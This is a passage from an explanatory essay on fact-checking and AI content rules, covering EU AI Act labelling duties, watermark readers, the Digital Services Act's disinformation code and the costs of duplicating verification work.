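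Kovalchuk (2026) explains in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that since 2 August, people and organisations that use the systems have also had to disclose certain deepfakes and AI-written texts on matters of public interest. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The rules don't require anyone to label content published before the duties began.

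Marking AI output should make fakes from cooperative companies easier to identify, but fact-checkers will still depend on the marks' owners for the software that reads them. A fact-checker may need ten readers if ten companies use different marks, but only one if they share a mark, in which case a single successful attack would defeat the marking for all ten. California's AI Transparency Act partly addresses this by requiring large AI companies to offer the public a free tool that recognises their own output. This gives more people access, but it doesn't provide a second reader for any company's mark.

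The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, and its code on disinformation is now a benchmark for judging whether they do. In theory, the EU could use this to stop a platform from dropping its only corrections without a replacement, but companies can leave parts of the code. Google Search, YouTube and LinkedIn have withdrawn from the code's entire chapter on fact-checking, according to the EFCSN. By March 2026 the European Commission had opened 14 investigations under the Act and found six breaches, but had fined only X.

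The Act also gives researchers a right to request public data, under Article 40(12). In 2025 Mozilla, the EFCSN and other organisations used it to ask several of the largest platforms for the 1,000 most viewed public posts in each EU country. The platforms refused, according to Full Fact. Researchers could have checked every post on those lists and counted the false ones that carried no correction, which they can't do in studies that start from posts already identified as false. Fact-checkers also asked Meta in 2023 for figures on the impact of their work in each country, but never received them. Those figures would have let outsiders run a simple removal test.

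### What redundancy costs

Most of these remedies require checking some items twice. Two desks that can each check 40 items a day will cover 80 if they divide the work, but only 40 if both check everything. Most suspect posts already go unchecked, and full duplication would leave even more unchecked. Checking twice makes sense for a few items, such as a video of a candidate in the last week of a campaign.

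Two verifiers will also sometimes disagree. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, they will give conflicting verdicts on 9.5% of items. A politician can then quote whichever verdict suits, and readers may conclude that nobody knows. Platforms can reduce this problem by deciding in advance how to handle conflicting verdicts. For example, they might show both verdicts with their evidence and not penalize the author until the fact-checkers have resolved the disagreement.

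Waiting for agreement also takes time. Suppose two desks receive the same video and each takes 6 hours on average to reach a verdict, as in the earlier queueing example. The first verdict will arrive after about 3 hours on average, and the second after about 9. A platform could compromise by attaching a cautious notice after the first verdict and a firm label once the second desk agrees.

A backup is hardest to justify when it relies on the verifier it is supposed to replace. Full Fact routinely asks the main AI chatbots about the claims it is checking, before and after it publishes, and finds that nearly all of them use its articles within hours, sometimes without credit. If Full Fact closed, the chatbots people turned to instead would lose one of their sources.
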